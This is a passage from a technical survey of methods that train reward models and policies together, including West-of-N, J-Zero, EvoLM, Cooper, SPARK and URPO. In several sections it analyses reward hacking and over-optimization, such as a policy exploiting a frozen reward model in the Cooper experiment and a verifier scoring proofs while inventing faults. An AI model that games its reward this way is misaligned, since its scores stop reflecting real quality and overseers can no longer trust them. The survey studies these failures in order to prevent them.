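In the fourth iteration, the previous reward model still scored the new policy's answers higher on 57.7 percent of prompts, while GPT-4's evaluation showed a clear decline. This pattern is typical of over-optimization, and it appeared even though the reward model had been updated in earlier iterations. A threshold of 50 percent would have accepted the new policy, and the next reward model would have been trained on pairs that labelled the worse policy's answers as better.

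## Other ways to label the reward model's training pairs

Mutual-Taught labels each pair according to which version of the policy wrote each answer. Several other methods train a reward model without new human labels but get the labels in other ways. In some, the reward model scores unlabelled answers and trains on its own rankings. In others, the label depends on how a model produced each answer, for example whether it first split the task into smaller parts. The source of the labels limits which of the reward model's mistakes training can correct.

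### Pairing the best and worst of many answers

The simplest way for a reward model to label its own data is to score two of the policy's answers and treat the higher-scoring one as if a person had chosen it. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) found that training on these pairs made a reward model slightly worse, and attributed this to wrong labels, which are common when two answers are about equally good.

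Their remedy is to have the policy write N answers, usually 64, and train only on the best and the worst. If $P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model gives to answer $y_i$ being better than $y_j$, the pair is

$$(y^+, y^-) = \arg\max_{y_i,\,y_j} P_\theta(y_i \succ y_j \mid x).$$

Comparing all 64 answers with one another would take 2,016 comparisons, so Pace and colleagues run a knockout tournament. They first compare the answers in 32 random pairs. They then compare winners with winners and losers with losers until one of each remains, for 94 comparisons in total. The new reward model trains on an equal mixture of these final pairs and the human comparisons that trained the base model.

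The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human comparisons. For the win rate, each reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate preference model compared that pick with a single ordinary summary.

| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of the picked summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| With self-labelled random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
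| With the best answer against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With the best answer against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

A gain of 1.6 points in accuracy is respectable, since doubling the number of human comparisons usually adds about one point. Pace and colleagues suggest that their pairs help more because the policy generated the answers in them, whereas the human comparisons often cover other models' answers.

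Another possible reason for the gain in accuracy is that the base model labelled the pairs by reading two summaries side by side, while the final reward model scores one at a time. Side-by-side models tend to be more accurate, and this one agreed with people 72.5 percent of the time, the same as the final reward model. On this dataset, the final model may therefore have only matched the accuracy of the model that labelled its training pairs. Pace and colleagues report that, across three datasets, the final models matched or surpassed the models that labelled their pairs.

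They also tried the method in a loop, with each new reward model labelling answers from the latest policy. Accuracy on the old human comparisons rose less than before, but the reward models got better at picking the best of the policy's own answers. Human comparisons still made up half the training data in every round, which probably helped keep the loop stable.

A theorem supports the selection rule. It assumes that the base model's probability is off by at most $\epsilon$ for any pair of answers, and that the policy can write at least one pair that people would order the same way every time. Under these assumptions, as N grows without limit, the label on the best-and-worst pair is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$, or 80 percent when $\epsilon = 0.1$. The error counts twice because the base model may overrate the pair it selects and underrate a better one.

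The guarantee is weakest when the base model is confidently wrong, which is when it matters most. If the base model gives a probability of 0.95 to a preference whose true probability is 0.25, then $\epsilon$ is at least 0.7 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore assumes that the base model doesn't make such mistakes. In the experiments, too, a less accurate base model led to smaller gains.

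### Adding the reward model's labels in stages

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, start with a small share of existing labels and let the reward model label the rest over several rounds. They train it on 15 percent of a preference dataset and hide the other labels. The model then scores both answers to each remaining prompt, and a sigmoid turns each score into a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability that the answer is good. The next step depends on these numbers:

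1. If enough pairs have one answer above 0.55 and the other below 0.45, the model trains on those pairs.
2. If not, it trains on pairs whose numbers differ by more than 0.3, even if both answers look good or both look bad.
3. If too few pairs meet either condition, training stops.

"Enough" meant about 600 in one of the datasets. Each round also keeps the pairs from earlier rounds.

A pair with scores of 0.80 and 0.30 meets the first condition, and a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 meets only the second. Huang and colleagues describe pairs that meet the first condition as the easy, high-confidence cases. But a pair with scores of 0.56 and 0.44 also meets it, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the higher-scoring answer in that pair has only a 62 percent chance of being preferred. They also tried stricter thresholds, up to 0.75 and 0.25, and found that the loosest ones gave the most consistent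 improvement.

These are the accuracies for Llama 3 8B on held-out pairs from four datasets:

| Dataset | 15% of labels | After self-labelling | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (assistant answers) | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| Summaries | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Stack Overflow | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |

Across three models and the same four datasets, self-labelling raised accuracy by 7.88 points on average. The first round contributed the most, about 4.5 points. A second round of easy pairs helped little and made Llama 2 13B worse on UltraFeedback. Accuracy rose again in the third round, when the models trained on the harder pairs.

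Some of the weakest starting models improved the most, the opposite of what Pace and colleagues found. One explanation is that a reward model with 56.9 percent accuracy, barely better than chance, had not learned all it could from its original labels. Longer training on those labels alone would be a useful comparison.

The method is also only half of a co-adaptation loop, because the answers come from existing datasets and the policy trains once, after the reward model has finished. Huang and colleagues suggest feeding the improved policy's answers back to the reward model but did not try it because of the computation required. The policy improved modestly. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3 8B won 36 percent of 320 MT-Bench comparisons against its earlier version and lost 29 percent.

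### Why these labels sharpen preferences but don't correct confident errors

When a reward model labels its own training pairs, each label matches its existing ranking. Training on those labels makes the model more confident in its rankings, whether or not they are correct.

Accuracy can still improve on other pairs, because what the model learns from obvious cases may outweigh its random errors in close ones, much as averaging can help Mutual-Taught. Consistent errors remain, and a confidence filter keeps them because the model assigns those labels high confidence.

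Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one can even make a consistent error more prominent. Suppose a reward model measures quality correctly but adds two points for an apology. Quality has a standard deviation of one point, and one answer in ten apologizes. Among 64 answers, about six apologize, and the best of these scores about 3.3 on average with the two extra points. The best of the other 58 scores about 2.3. The chosen answer will therefore usually apologize, and the rejected one almost never will. Only 18 percent of random pairs would contain exactly one answer that apologizes.

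Most of the labels in this example are correct, because the chosen answer is usually much better than the rejected one. The next reward model still learns from these pairs to give higher scores to answers with apologies, because an apology predicts the label so well. Checking the labels' accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that accuracy never falls from one round to the next, provided that confident labels are right more than half the time. That condition would be reasonable if the wrong labels were random, because enough data would cancel them out, but a model's own mistakes tend to follow a pattern, which more data repeats. Accuracy also fell in practice, in the second round with Llama 2 13B.

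### Labels that come from an answer's origin

Training can reverse a confident mistake only if its labels can differ from the judge's verdicts. Labels based on an answer's origin can differ because they don't require anyone to score the answer first. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, the source of the rejected answers determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Rejected answers may come from the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial model or people.

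*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the real continuation of a web page as the chosen text and a continuation from elsewhere in the same training batch as the rejected text. These labels need no annotator and should rarely be wrong. But if the page is about sticking doors and the rejected text is about tax returns, a reward model can pick the real continuation just by matching topics. It may learn little about which of two answers about doors is better. The model would learn finer distinctions from more similar answers, but it is harder to tell which of those is better from their origin alone.

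### J-Zero trains a task writer, an answerer and a judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of origin-based label in a loop that also generates its own tasks. The task writer, called the Challenger, and the answerer, called the Solver, start as copies of the same base model. The judge is a separate reward model, which in the main experiments starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model with 8 billion parameters. The "zero" in the name means that the loop adds no outside tasks or labels, but the judge had learned from preference data before the loop began.

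Each iteration has three stages:

1. The task writer trains for 5 steps. It writes tasks, the answerer attempts each one several times, and the judge scores the attempts. GRPO rewards the task writer for tasks with low scores.
2. The task writer stays frozen and writes a larger pool of tasks. The answerer trains for 15 steps, again with GRPO, on the tasks where the judge's scores vary most.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to held-out tasks.

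If $\bar r$ is the judge's average score for the attempts at a task, the task writer's reward for a well-formed task is

$$r^{C} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \bar r - r^{\mathrm{rep}}\big),$$

where $r^{\mathrm{rep}}$ is a penalty that grows with the number of similar tasks in the batch. If four attempts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. With a repetition penalty of 0.1, the reward is 0.4. Malformed tasks get a negative reward.

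The same four scores would make this a good task for training the answerer, because GRPO relies on differences between them. But a large spread may also mean the judge is inconsistent on that task, and the selection rule cannot detect this.

The judge's training pairs come equally from two sources. In a *role pair*, the answerer and the task writer both answer the same task, and the answerer's response becomes the chosen one. Chu and colleagues reason that the answerer has trained to answer well, while the task writer has trained only to write difficult tasks.

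In a *subtask pair*, the task writer splits the task into three to five parts, the answerer solves each part, and the task writer combines the results. The combined answer is labeled as chosen and the answerer's ordinary response as rejected. For example, one generated task is to plan a week's family trip from New York to Paris, which is split into transport, hotels, children's activities, restaurants and the format of the itinerary. Smaller questions should be easier to answer well, so the combined answer may be better than anything the model would write in one attempt. The idea comes from iterated amplification, an earlier proposal for supervising difficult tasks by breaking them down.

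Role pairs train the judge to recognize answers worse than the answerer's usual ones. Subtask pairs are meant to show it answers that are better than usual, because without such examples it might not recognize the answerer's next improvement.

### How often the labels were right

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from outside the loop, compare the two answers in every training pair. It saw each pair in both orders, and they left out ties. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

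| Pair type | Agreement at iteration 1 | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Role pairs | 87.9% | fell to about 66% |
| Subtask pairs | 21.1% | above 50% from iteration 4, later about 70–80% |

At the first iteration, the subtask labels were much worse than random. The answerer could not yet solve the parts reliably, so splitting the task usually made the final answer worse. With equal numbers of both pair types, only about 55 percent of the combined labels agreed with Claude. Chu and colleagues argue that the two types complement each other because the subtask labels are reliable late, when the other type no longer is. But the loop used both from the start, so the judge trained on misleading subtask pairs. A simple alternative would have been to add the subtask pairs only after the third iteration.

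The early errors may have done little damage because each judge update is small, with a low learning rate and about 512 pairs (eight steps with batches of 64). However, repeated errors could build up because each iteration continues from the previous version of the judge, whereas Mutual-Taught restarts from the original reward model.

Chu and colleagues attribute the decline in role-pair agreement to the tasks getting harder, so that both models struggle and give more similar answers. That is plausible, but other explanations are possible. The early pairs may have been unusually easy to judge, because base models often repeat themselves or leave answers unfinished, and the instructions to Claude penalized such failures heavily. The answerer may also have gradually learned habits that J-Zero's judge rewards but Claude doesn't.

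This last possibility points to a weakness in the role labels. The answerer learned from the judge's scores in stage 2, so the judge's biases can return through the answerer's new training data, as in Mutual-Taught, even though the labels don't use the judge's current scores. Subtask pairs are less exposed to this because the answerer helps to write both answers. They could still teach the judge to reward features of the combining step, such as long answers that cover every part.

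### A better judge and ten iterations of gains

The judge nevertheless improved on RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs that tests whether a reward model can separate quality from style. Average accuracy rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one:

| RM-Bench pairs | Before the loop | After the loop |
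|---|---|---|
| Easy (the better answer is more elaborate) | 97.40% | 96.66% |
| Hard (the better answer is plainer) | 85.08% | 89.85% |

Accuracy rose on the hard pairs, fell on the easy ones, and stayed the same on normal pairs. This is good evidence, at least over these iterations, that the loop did not mainly teach the judge to like elaborate answers, which should have raised accuracy on the easy pairs and lowered it on the hard ones. Accuracy improved most on chat, by 3.70 points, and barely changed on safety, where it was already near 99 percent. However, the judge had most of its ability before the loop started.

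The policy also improved over ten iterations, with the 4-billion-parameter model's average rising from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. R-Zero and G-Zero, two earlier loops that also generate their own tasks but don't train a judge, peaked after two iterations. Removing the subtask pairs lowered J-Zero's overall score by 1.6 points and removing the role pairs lowered it by 1.0, so each type seems to help a little.

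Chu and colleagues stopped each method as soon as its average score fell on either group of benchmarks, and kept the last checkpoint before the fall. This rule guarantees that each method's curve rises until it ends, so the useful finding is that J-Zero lasted ten iterations. A brief dip could also end a run that would have recovered. The loop itself needs no new labels, but people wrote the benchmarks that determined when to stop.

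Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained much less, rising only from 30.6 to 31.7 overall. Part of the large improvement in the main experiments may therefore come from teaching a base model to behave like an assistant, which is easier than improving a model that already does.

### EvoLM trains a model to write the grading criteria

EvoLM, a method from Li and colleagues, writes out the judge's standards as text, whereas in J-Zero they are implicit in the judge's parameters. EvoLM trains one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write a *rubric* for each question, a short list of weighted grading criteria. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, uses the rubric to score each answer from 0 to 1. This small judge stays frozen, so only the criteria it applies can change.

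Training alternates between the two skills every 50 steps. In the answering phase, the model writes a rubric and eight answers to each question, the judge scores the answers, and GRPO trains on the scores. In the rubric phase, the model writes several rubrics for a question that comes with a preference pair, and GRPO favours the rubrics that best separate the two answers. With $a^+$ as the chosen answer, $a^-$ as the rejected one and $J(q,r,a)$ as the judge's score under rubric $r$, the reward is

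$$R = 0.7\,\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big) + 0.3\,F(r),$$

where $F(r)$ is 1 if the rubric follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads the judge to score the answers at 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. One that leads to 0.6 and 0.7 earns 0.23, because it ranks them the wrong way round.

The format term was necessary. When the reward used the score difference alone, 67 percent of rubrics were still valid after 1,000 steps, compared with 99 percent when it also included the format term.

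*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, another version of the work, uses a simpler reward of 1 for ranking the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. It reports an average of 69.5 percent on twelve benchmarks, compared with 69.3 percent for the reward above. With an even smaller judge of 0.6 billion parameters, the two versions report 70.0 and 67.9 percent, so differences of one or two points between EvoLM's settings probably mean little.

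### Three ways to make pairs for the rubrics

The pairs all come from the model's own answers. Li and colleagues describe three ways to make them:

| Pair type | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | When the label can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal contrast | From the current policy | From 20 to 100 steps earlier | The policy has become worse at the question, or both answers are equally good |
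| Inferred question | An answer to the real question | An answer to a question guessed from the first answer | The guess is accurate, so the answers differ only by chance |
| Rubric-conditioned | Written with a rubric in view | Written without it | The rubric asks for something useless, and the model supplies it |

An inferred-question pair could start with the question about why a wooden door sticks in summer and how to fix it. From an answer that mostly describes repairs, the model might guess that the question was "How do I fix a sticking door?" A new answer to the guessed question would probably leave out the cause, and a good rubric for the original question should penalize that omission.

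Rubric-conditioned pairs are the most circular. If a rubric requires an apology, the model can easily add one, and a rubric that checks for apologies will then separate the two answers perfectly.

The paper is inconsistent about which pairs it used. In the main text, the default configuration samples all three types equally, but in the ablation table and an appendix, the main setting is temporal contrast alone. Temporal contrast alone produced the headline average of 69.3 percent, compared with 67.8 percent for all three types together and 68.6 percent for each of the other two alone.

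Li and colleagues do not report an outside check of these labels like the one for J-Zero. Temporal contrast relies on the policy improving over at most 100 steps, and on many questions the policy can't improve much. Every version of Qwen3-8B in their main comparison scored between 94 and 96 percent on GSM8K, so on easy mathematics both answers in a pair will usually be right. The label then rewards a rubric for separating the answers by some other difference, which may have nothing to do with quality.

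### How accurate the rubrics became

Li and colleagues tested the rubrics by having the frozen judge use them to rank answers on two benchmarks:

| Source of the rubrics | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 26.2% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 41.3% |
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 44.4% |

Training clearly improved the rubrics, although the scores are still low. JudgeBench consists of pairs, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Tied scores may count as errors, which would explain results below that. The judge also limits the scores, which rose to 62.4 and 63.4 percent when the larger Qwen3-8B applied the same trained rubrics. A conventional reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, reached 86.4 percent on RewardBench 2.

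On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with criteria written by experts, rankings based on EvoLM's rubrics agreed with rankings based on the experts' criteria 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for untrained Qwen3-8B and 52.5 percent for GPT-4.1. The training data was general-purpose, so some of what the model learned carried over to medicine, but agreement was still fairly weak.

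High accuracy on these benchmarks did not predict a better policy. Of the five pair settings that Li and colleagues tested, using all three pair types gave the highest rubric accuracy (49.3 percent on RewardBench 2) but the weakest policy. The lead over a policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B was 1.8 points. All of it came from two coding benchmarks, and the two policies were about equal on average across the other ten.

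### When the rubric contains the answer

The criteria became longer and more specific during training. Their average length grew from 59 to 112 characters between steps 100 and 1,000. The share that were only a short label, such as "Flow and Coherence", fell from 23.5 to 0.3 percent, while the share that contained a specific value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 percent.

One test question is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as whether the answer uses a correct method to find the maximum. A small judge model would have to follow the mathematics to apply them. After training, Qwen3-8B put 80 percent of the weight on whether the answer is 144, which the judge can check by looking for the number.

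The prompt for writing rubrics partly explains this. For questions with a short checkable answer, it tells the model to state the expected answer in the main criterion and give that criterion a weight such as 0.8, although it also forbids assuming any specific answer. The number 144 was already in the rubric at step 100. Li and colleagues present this as a strategy that the model discovered, because specific criteria help a weak judge to separate answers. They are partly right. The prompt didn't change during training, so the later rise to 19.3 percent shows that the reward strengthened the habit.

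Some specific values in a rubric come straight from the question and are easy to copy correctly. For example, one writing task requires three paragraphs that each use the word "innovation" at least twice, and the trained rubric repeats those requirements. But the model has to solve the problem to put the 144 in its rubric. Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4 that reference solutions help judges, but here the reference comes from the model in training.

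Suppose the rubric for the rectangle wrongly listed 120 as the answer instead of 144. In eight attempts, the model answers 144 five times and 120 three times. The judge gives each correct answer 0.2 for the remaining criteria and each wrong answer 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.39, so GRPO assigns advantages of about −0.8 to the correct answers and +1.3 to the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answer more likely, even though most of the model's attempts were right.

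The rubric phase can correct the error only if the policy is moving towards the right answer. If the current answer is 144 and an earlier one was 120, the faulty rubric gets a reward of 0.7 × (0.2 − 1.0) + 0.3 = −0.26, and training discourages it. If both answers are 144, the rubric gets 0.3 for its format and nothing for its content. But if the answering phase has moved the policy from 144 to 120, the same rubric gets 0.86, and training reinforces the error.

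The model writes a new rubric each time a question comes up, so occasional mistakes should average out if most of its rubrics contain the right answer. Problems that it usually gets wrong are more dangerous. The same parameters produce the rubrics and the answers, so both are likely to contain the same error, which the small judge can't detect.

A milder version of the problem affects questions with no single right answer. For a question from someone overwhelmed by dread, the trained rubric puts 60 percent of the weight on practical ways of coping, with grounding techniques, self-compassion and professional help as examples. A judge that matches text may mark down an equally good answer that suggests something else.

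Li and colleagues do not report how often the expected answers were wrong. Mathematics scores hardly differed from those of the policy trained with untrained rubrics, at 95.8 against 95.5 percent on GSM8K and 94.5 against 94.6 percent on MATH. Wrong expected answers evidently did no visible harm, but the model could already solve nearly all of these problems. Harder problems would be a better test, because the model's expected answers would often be wrong.

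## Loops that also use answers a program can check

Most of the loops described so far assume that one answer is better, for instance because a newer policy wrote it. For some prompts, a program can check whether an answer is correct. A mathematics problem may come with a known answer, and a coding task with tests that correct code must pass. Training a policy on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Several newer methods also use the checks to train a judge.

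No person compares answers in these checks, but they bring in information that neither the policy nor the judge produced. Suppose both models give 2 as the solution to 3(x − 2) = 12, because they subtract the last 2 instead of adding it. Labels from either model would repeat the mistake. A rule that compares each answer with the stored solution, 6, marks 2 as wrong however confident the models are. Someone had to supply the 6, but only once, and the rule can use it to label any number of later attempts without new human labels. This outside information covers only the final result, and only for prompts that have one.

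### Cooper updates the reward model and the policy together

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, first tested how rule-based checking fails. They ran 1,098 solutions through Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the reference. It accepted 360 solutions, and 345 of them were correct (96 percent precision). But it rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because the answer was in an unexpected format, so about 28 percent of its rejections were wrong. Its acceptances are therefore reliable labels, much more so than its rejections.

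Cooper therefore uses the rule to find correct answers and creates wrong ones another way. Its reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It first trained on 58,700 solutions that Math-Verify and another language model had labelled the same way. Each step of the loop then works like this:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and VerifyRM scores them.
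2. The rule identifies correct answers, and Cooper picks one at random.
3. An assistant model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If the rule accepts the rewritten answer, the assistant tries again.
4. GRPO updates the policy using VerifyRM's scores. The pair of correct and altered answers updates VerifyRM with the Bradley–Terry loss.

If step 2 or 3 fails, the question doesn't contribute to VerifyRM's update. The assistant is a copy of the policy's starting model, so it adds no knowledge from a stronger model.

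Some altered answers may still be correct. If the assistant left 10 percent of them correct, then at the rates above the rule would reject 37 percent of those and 97 percent of the wrong ones, so about 4 percent of the answers labelled as wrong would be correct. The real share is probably lower, because the assistant starts from answers in a format the rule can parse. *StructReward* (2026), a later method for reasoning about text and images, controls the alteration more tightly by changing exactly one step of a solution.

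Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with training on the rule alone and with training on a frozen VerifyRM. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen VerifyRM | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper prints an average of 38.9 percent for Qwen with the frozen VerifyRM, but the five scores behind it average 29.2.

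The frozen reward model failed even though it was given the correct answer to every question. Around step 120, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58 percent to below 52, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it did little to keep the policy within the range where the frozen model was reliable.

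VerifyRM's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7 percent throughout Cooper's training, so the updates evidently didn't make it better at judging ordinary solutions. They probably corrected its scores for the unusual answers that the policy would otherwise have learned to exploit, and a fixed benchmark doesn't include those answers.

Cooper's advantage over the rule alone was only about half a point on each model, which could be noise. The experiment shows convincingly that updating a reward model can prevent a collapse, but it gives little reason to use a reward model for problems where a rule already works.

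### SPARK turns checked answers into judging tasks

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards discards each batch of answers after one update. Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, reuse them to teach the same model to judge. Suppose the model answers the equation above four times and gets 6, 6, 2 and 14/3. The rule gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and GRPO makes the two correct solutions more likely. The same four answers then supply three kinds of task:

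- **Single answers:** The model decides whether 2 is correct. The right verdict is no.
- **Pairs:** The model chooses between 6 and 2.
- **Reflection:** The model sees a wrong answer and has to produce a correct one.

The rule has already checked each answer, so the correct verdicts require no extra work. The tasks also stay current as the policy changes, because they contain its latest mistakes. SPARK needs questions with known answers, about 19,000 for its main model, but no human preferences.

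In Liu and colleagues' method, a rule supplies the policy's reward throughout, so the policy can't exploit the judge during training. Learning to judge can help the policy only through the shared parameters, or after training, when the model checks its answers and tries again. This differs from the paper's description of a loop in which better judging gives the policy a better training signal.

They tested a vision-language model, which can read images, and a text-only model, each with 7 billion parameters. "Judging" is the average score on benchmarks for reward models:

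| Training | Mathematics, with images | Judging, with images | Mathematics, text only | Judging, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| GRPO on answering | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| GRPO on answering and judging | 56.5 | 52.7 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

Training the vision-language model only to answer accounted for 8.0 of its 12.1-point gain in judging. The same training slightly lowered the text-only model's judging score. Better answering therefore doesn't reliably improve judging, although Yuan and colleagues had hoped it would in their self-rewarding experiments.

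SPARK's training adds less than the mathematics scores suggest. SPARK's score of 58.8 appears to include self-checking after training, because Liu and colleagues report the same figure in their comparison of self-checking methods. The model that GRPO trained only to answer scored 56.6 with self-checking, which narrows SPARK's lead from 3.6 to 2.2 points. Self-checking lowered the untrained model's score from 49.1 to 39.9 because that model often misjudged its own answers.

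The approach may also work less well for code. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, adapted it to a 3-billion-parameter coding model, using unit tests as the check, and compared it with GRPO on the tests alone. After five iterations, the adapted version solved 77.1 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark held out of training. Plain GRPO solved 79.6 percent, the same as the original model. The adapted version's KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of plain GRPO. In the sixth iteration, its pass rate on the training problems reached a new high of 69.6 percent, but its HumanEval score stayed below the original model's.

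The difference on HumanEval is about four problems in a single run, so the much larger drift is the more reliable finding. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest that judging and coding interfere because a verdict is one token and a solution is a whole program. But their training put 20 times as much weight on repairing failed programs as on comparing two programs, and it left out single-answer judging, so the result is mainly a warning about training on repairs. The adapted version also took more training steps than plain GRPO, which may explain part of the drift.

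### One model as player and referee

SPARK's judge never rewards the policy, but in URPO it does. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, call the two roles of their model the "player", which answers, and the "referee", which grades. They train both with GRPO on a mixture of three kinds of data:

| Data | What the model does | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding problems | Answers | A rule checks the result |
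| Existing preference data | Scores several answers | The known ranking |
| Open-ended prompts | Writes eight answers, then scores them | The model's own scores |

The reward for judging is Kendall's τ, which measures how closely the order of the model's scores matches the known ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for a perfect match. CREAM uses the same measure. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on checkable problems and preference data. After that, once its judgments have improved, it starts to grade its own open-ended answers.

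Lu and colleagues report a score of 44.84 on AlpacaEval 2 for following instructions and 85.15 on RewardBench for judging. These scores come from two different models, as the results for Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| GRPO with a separate, frozen reward model | 42.2 | 32.7 | 83.6 (the reward model) |
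| URPO, all three kinds of data | 44.8 | 35.7 | – |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 31.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.1 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| URPO without preference data | – | – | 62.4 |

The best model for open-ended answers has no reported RewardBench score. The model that scored 85.2 on RewardBench did much worse on AlpacaEval than before training. With all three kinds of data, URPO still beat training with a separate reward model on both instructions and mathematics, so one model can learn both to answer and to judge answers reasonably well.

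Human judgments are still important. One of the five preference datasets, HelpSteer3, contains human comparisons, and the judge was far weaker without any preference data. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model's own grades are not enough to develop a reliable judge. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* similarly recommends combining a model's critiques with safeguards such as external validation.

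The method also depends on the starting model. Reinforcement learning on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B became unstable and collapsed, so Lu and colleagues switched to a version with extra training on reasoning data.

### Adding self-judgments to a checked outcome

A model's own judgments can also fill the gaps between checks. An agent that has to carry out a long task, such as finding a product on a website, may learn only at the end whether it succeeded. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had agents write a short assessment of their progress before each action. Their method, Self-Guide, turns each assessment into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1 and adds the total to the reward for success:

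$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t.$$

Here $R_{\text{env}}$ is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, $r_t$ is the reward for the assessment at step $t$, and $\lambda$ controls how much the assessments count. With $\lambda = 1$, an agent that fails after 12 favourable assessments gets 1.2, which is more than an agent gets for succeeding after 12 neutral ones. Self-Guide limits this risk by keeping $\lambda$ at 0 for the first 40 training steps, raising it to 1 by step 50, and lowering it back towards 0 between steps 70 and 80.

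On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO succeeded 86.7 percent of the time. Having the model write an assessment of its progress before acting raised this to 91.4 percent, and rewarding it for the assessments raised it to 96.9 percent. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the corresponding figures were 71.9, 77.3 and 78.1 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from writing the assessments, and rewarding them helped more on ALFWorld than on WebShop.

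### Kimi K2's critic

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's report on a released model, describes a loop of this kind. For tasks that no program can fully check, such as creative writing, the model compares its own answers in pairs and uses the results as rewards. Kimi's web page on the model gives research reports as another example of such tasks.

The critic, which is the model in its judging role, first trains on public and in-house preference datasets. It then compares answers using three sets of written criteria. One set describes the values the assistant should have, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and people on Moonshot's data team wrote the third for particular kinds of instructions. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps training on the policy's latest answers to prompts whose answers a program can check.

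This addresses a weakness of ordinary self-rewarding, in which nothing outside the model corrects the judge after the start. According to the report, the updates ground the critic's more subjective judgments in verifiable data, but its account of the loop includes no comparison with a critic that didn't get these updates. The loop clearly relies on human judgment, but it is unclear how heavily, because the account doesn't give the number of human preferences or criteria.

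### DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer and verifier

A rule can check a numerical answer but not a proof written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. If the expert scores a proof $s$ and the verifier scores it $s'$, the verifier's reward is $1 - |s'-s|$, provided its answer has the right format.

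The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Experts therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and Shao and colleagues used these scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults are real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. These quality scores also came from the meta-verifier, so they aren't an independent test of the gain.

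The proof writer then trains on the verifier's scores. It also has to assess its own proof, and its reward, again for the correct format, is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{proof}} = s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the quality of its self-assessment. If a writer produces a worthless proof and describes its faults accurately, it earns 0.24. If it gives the same proof full marks, it earns nothing. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

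As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. Shao and colleagues automated the labels by running the verifier many times on each proof:

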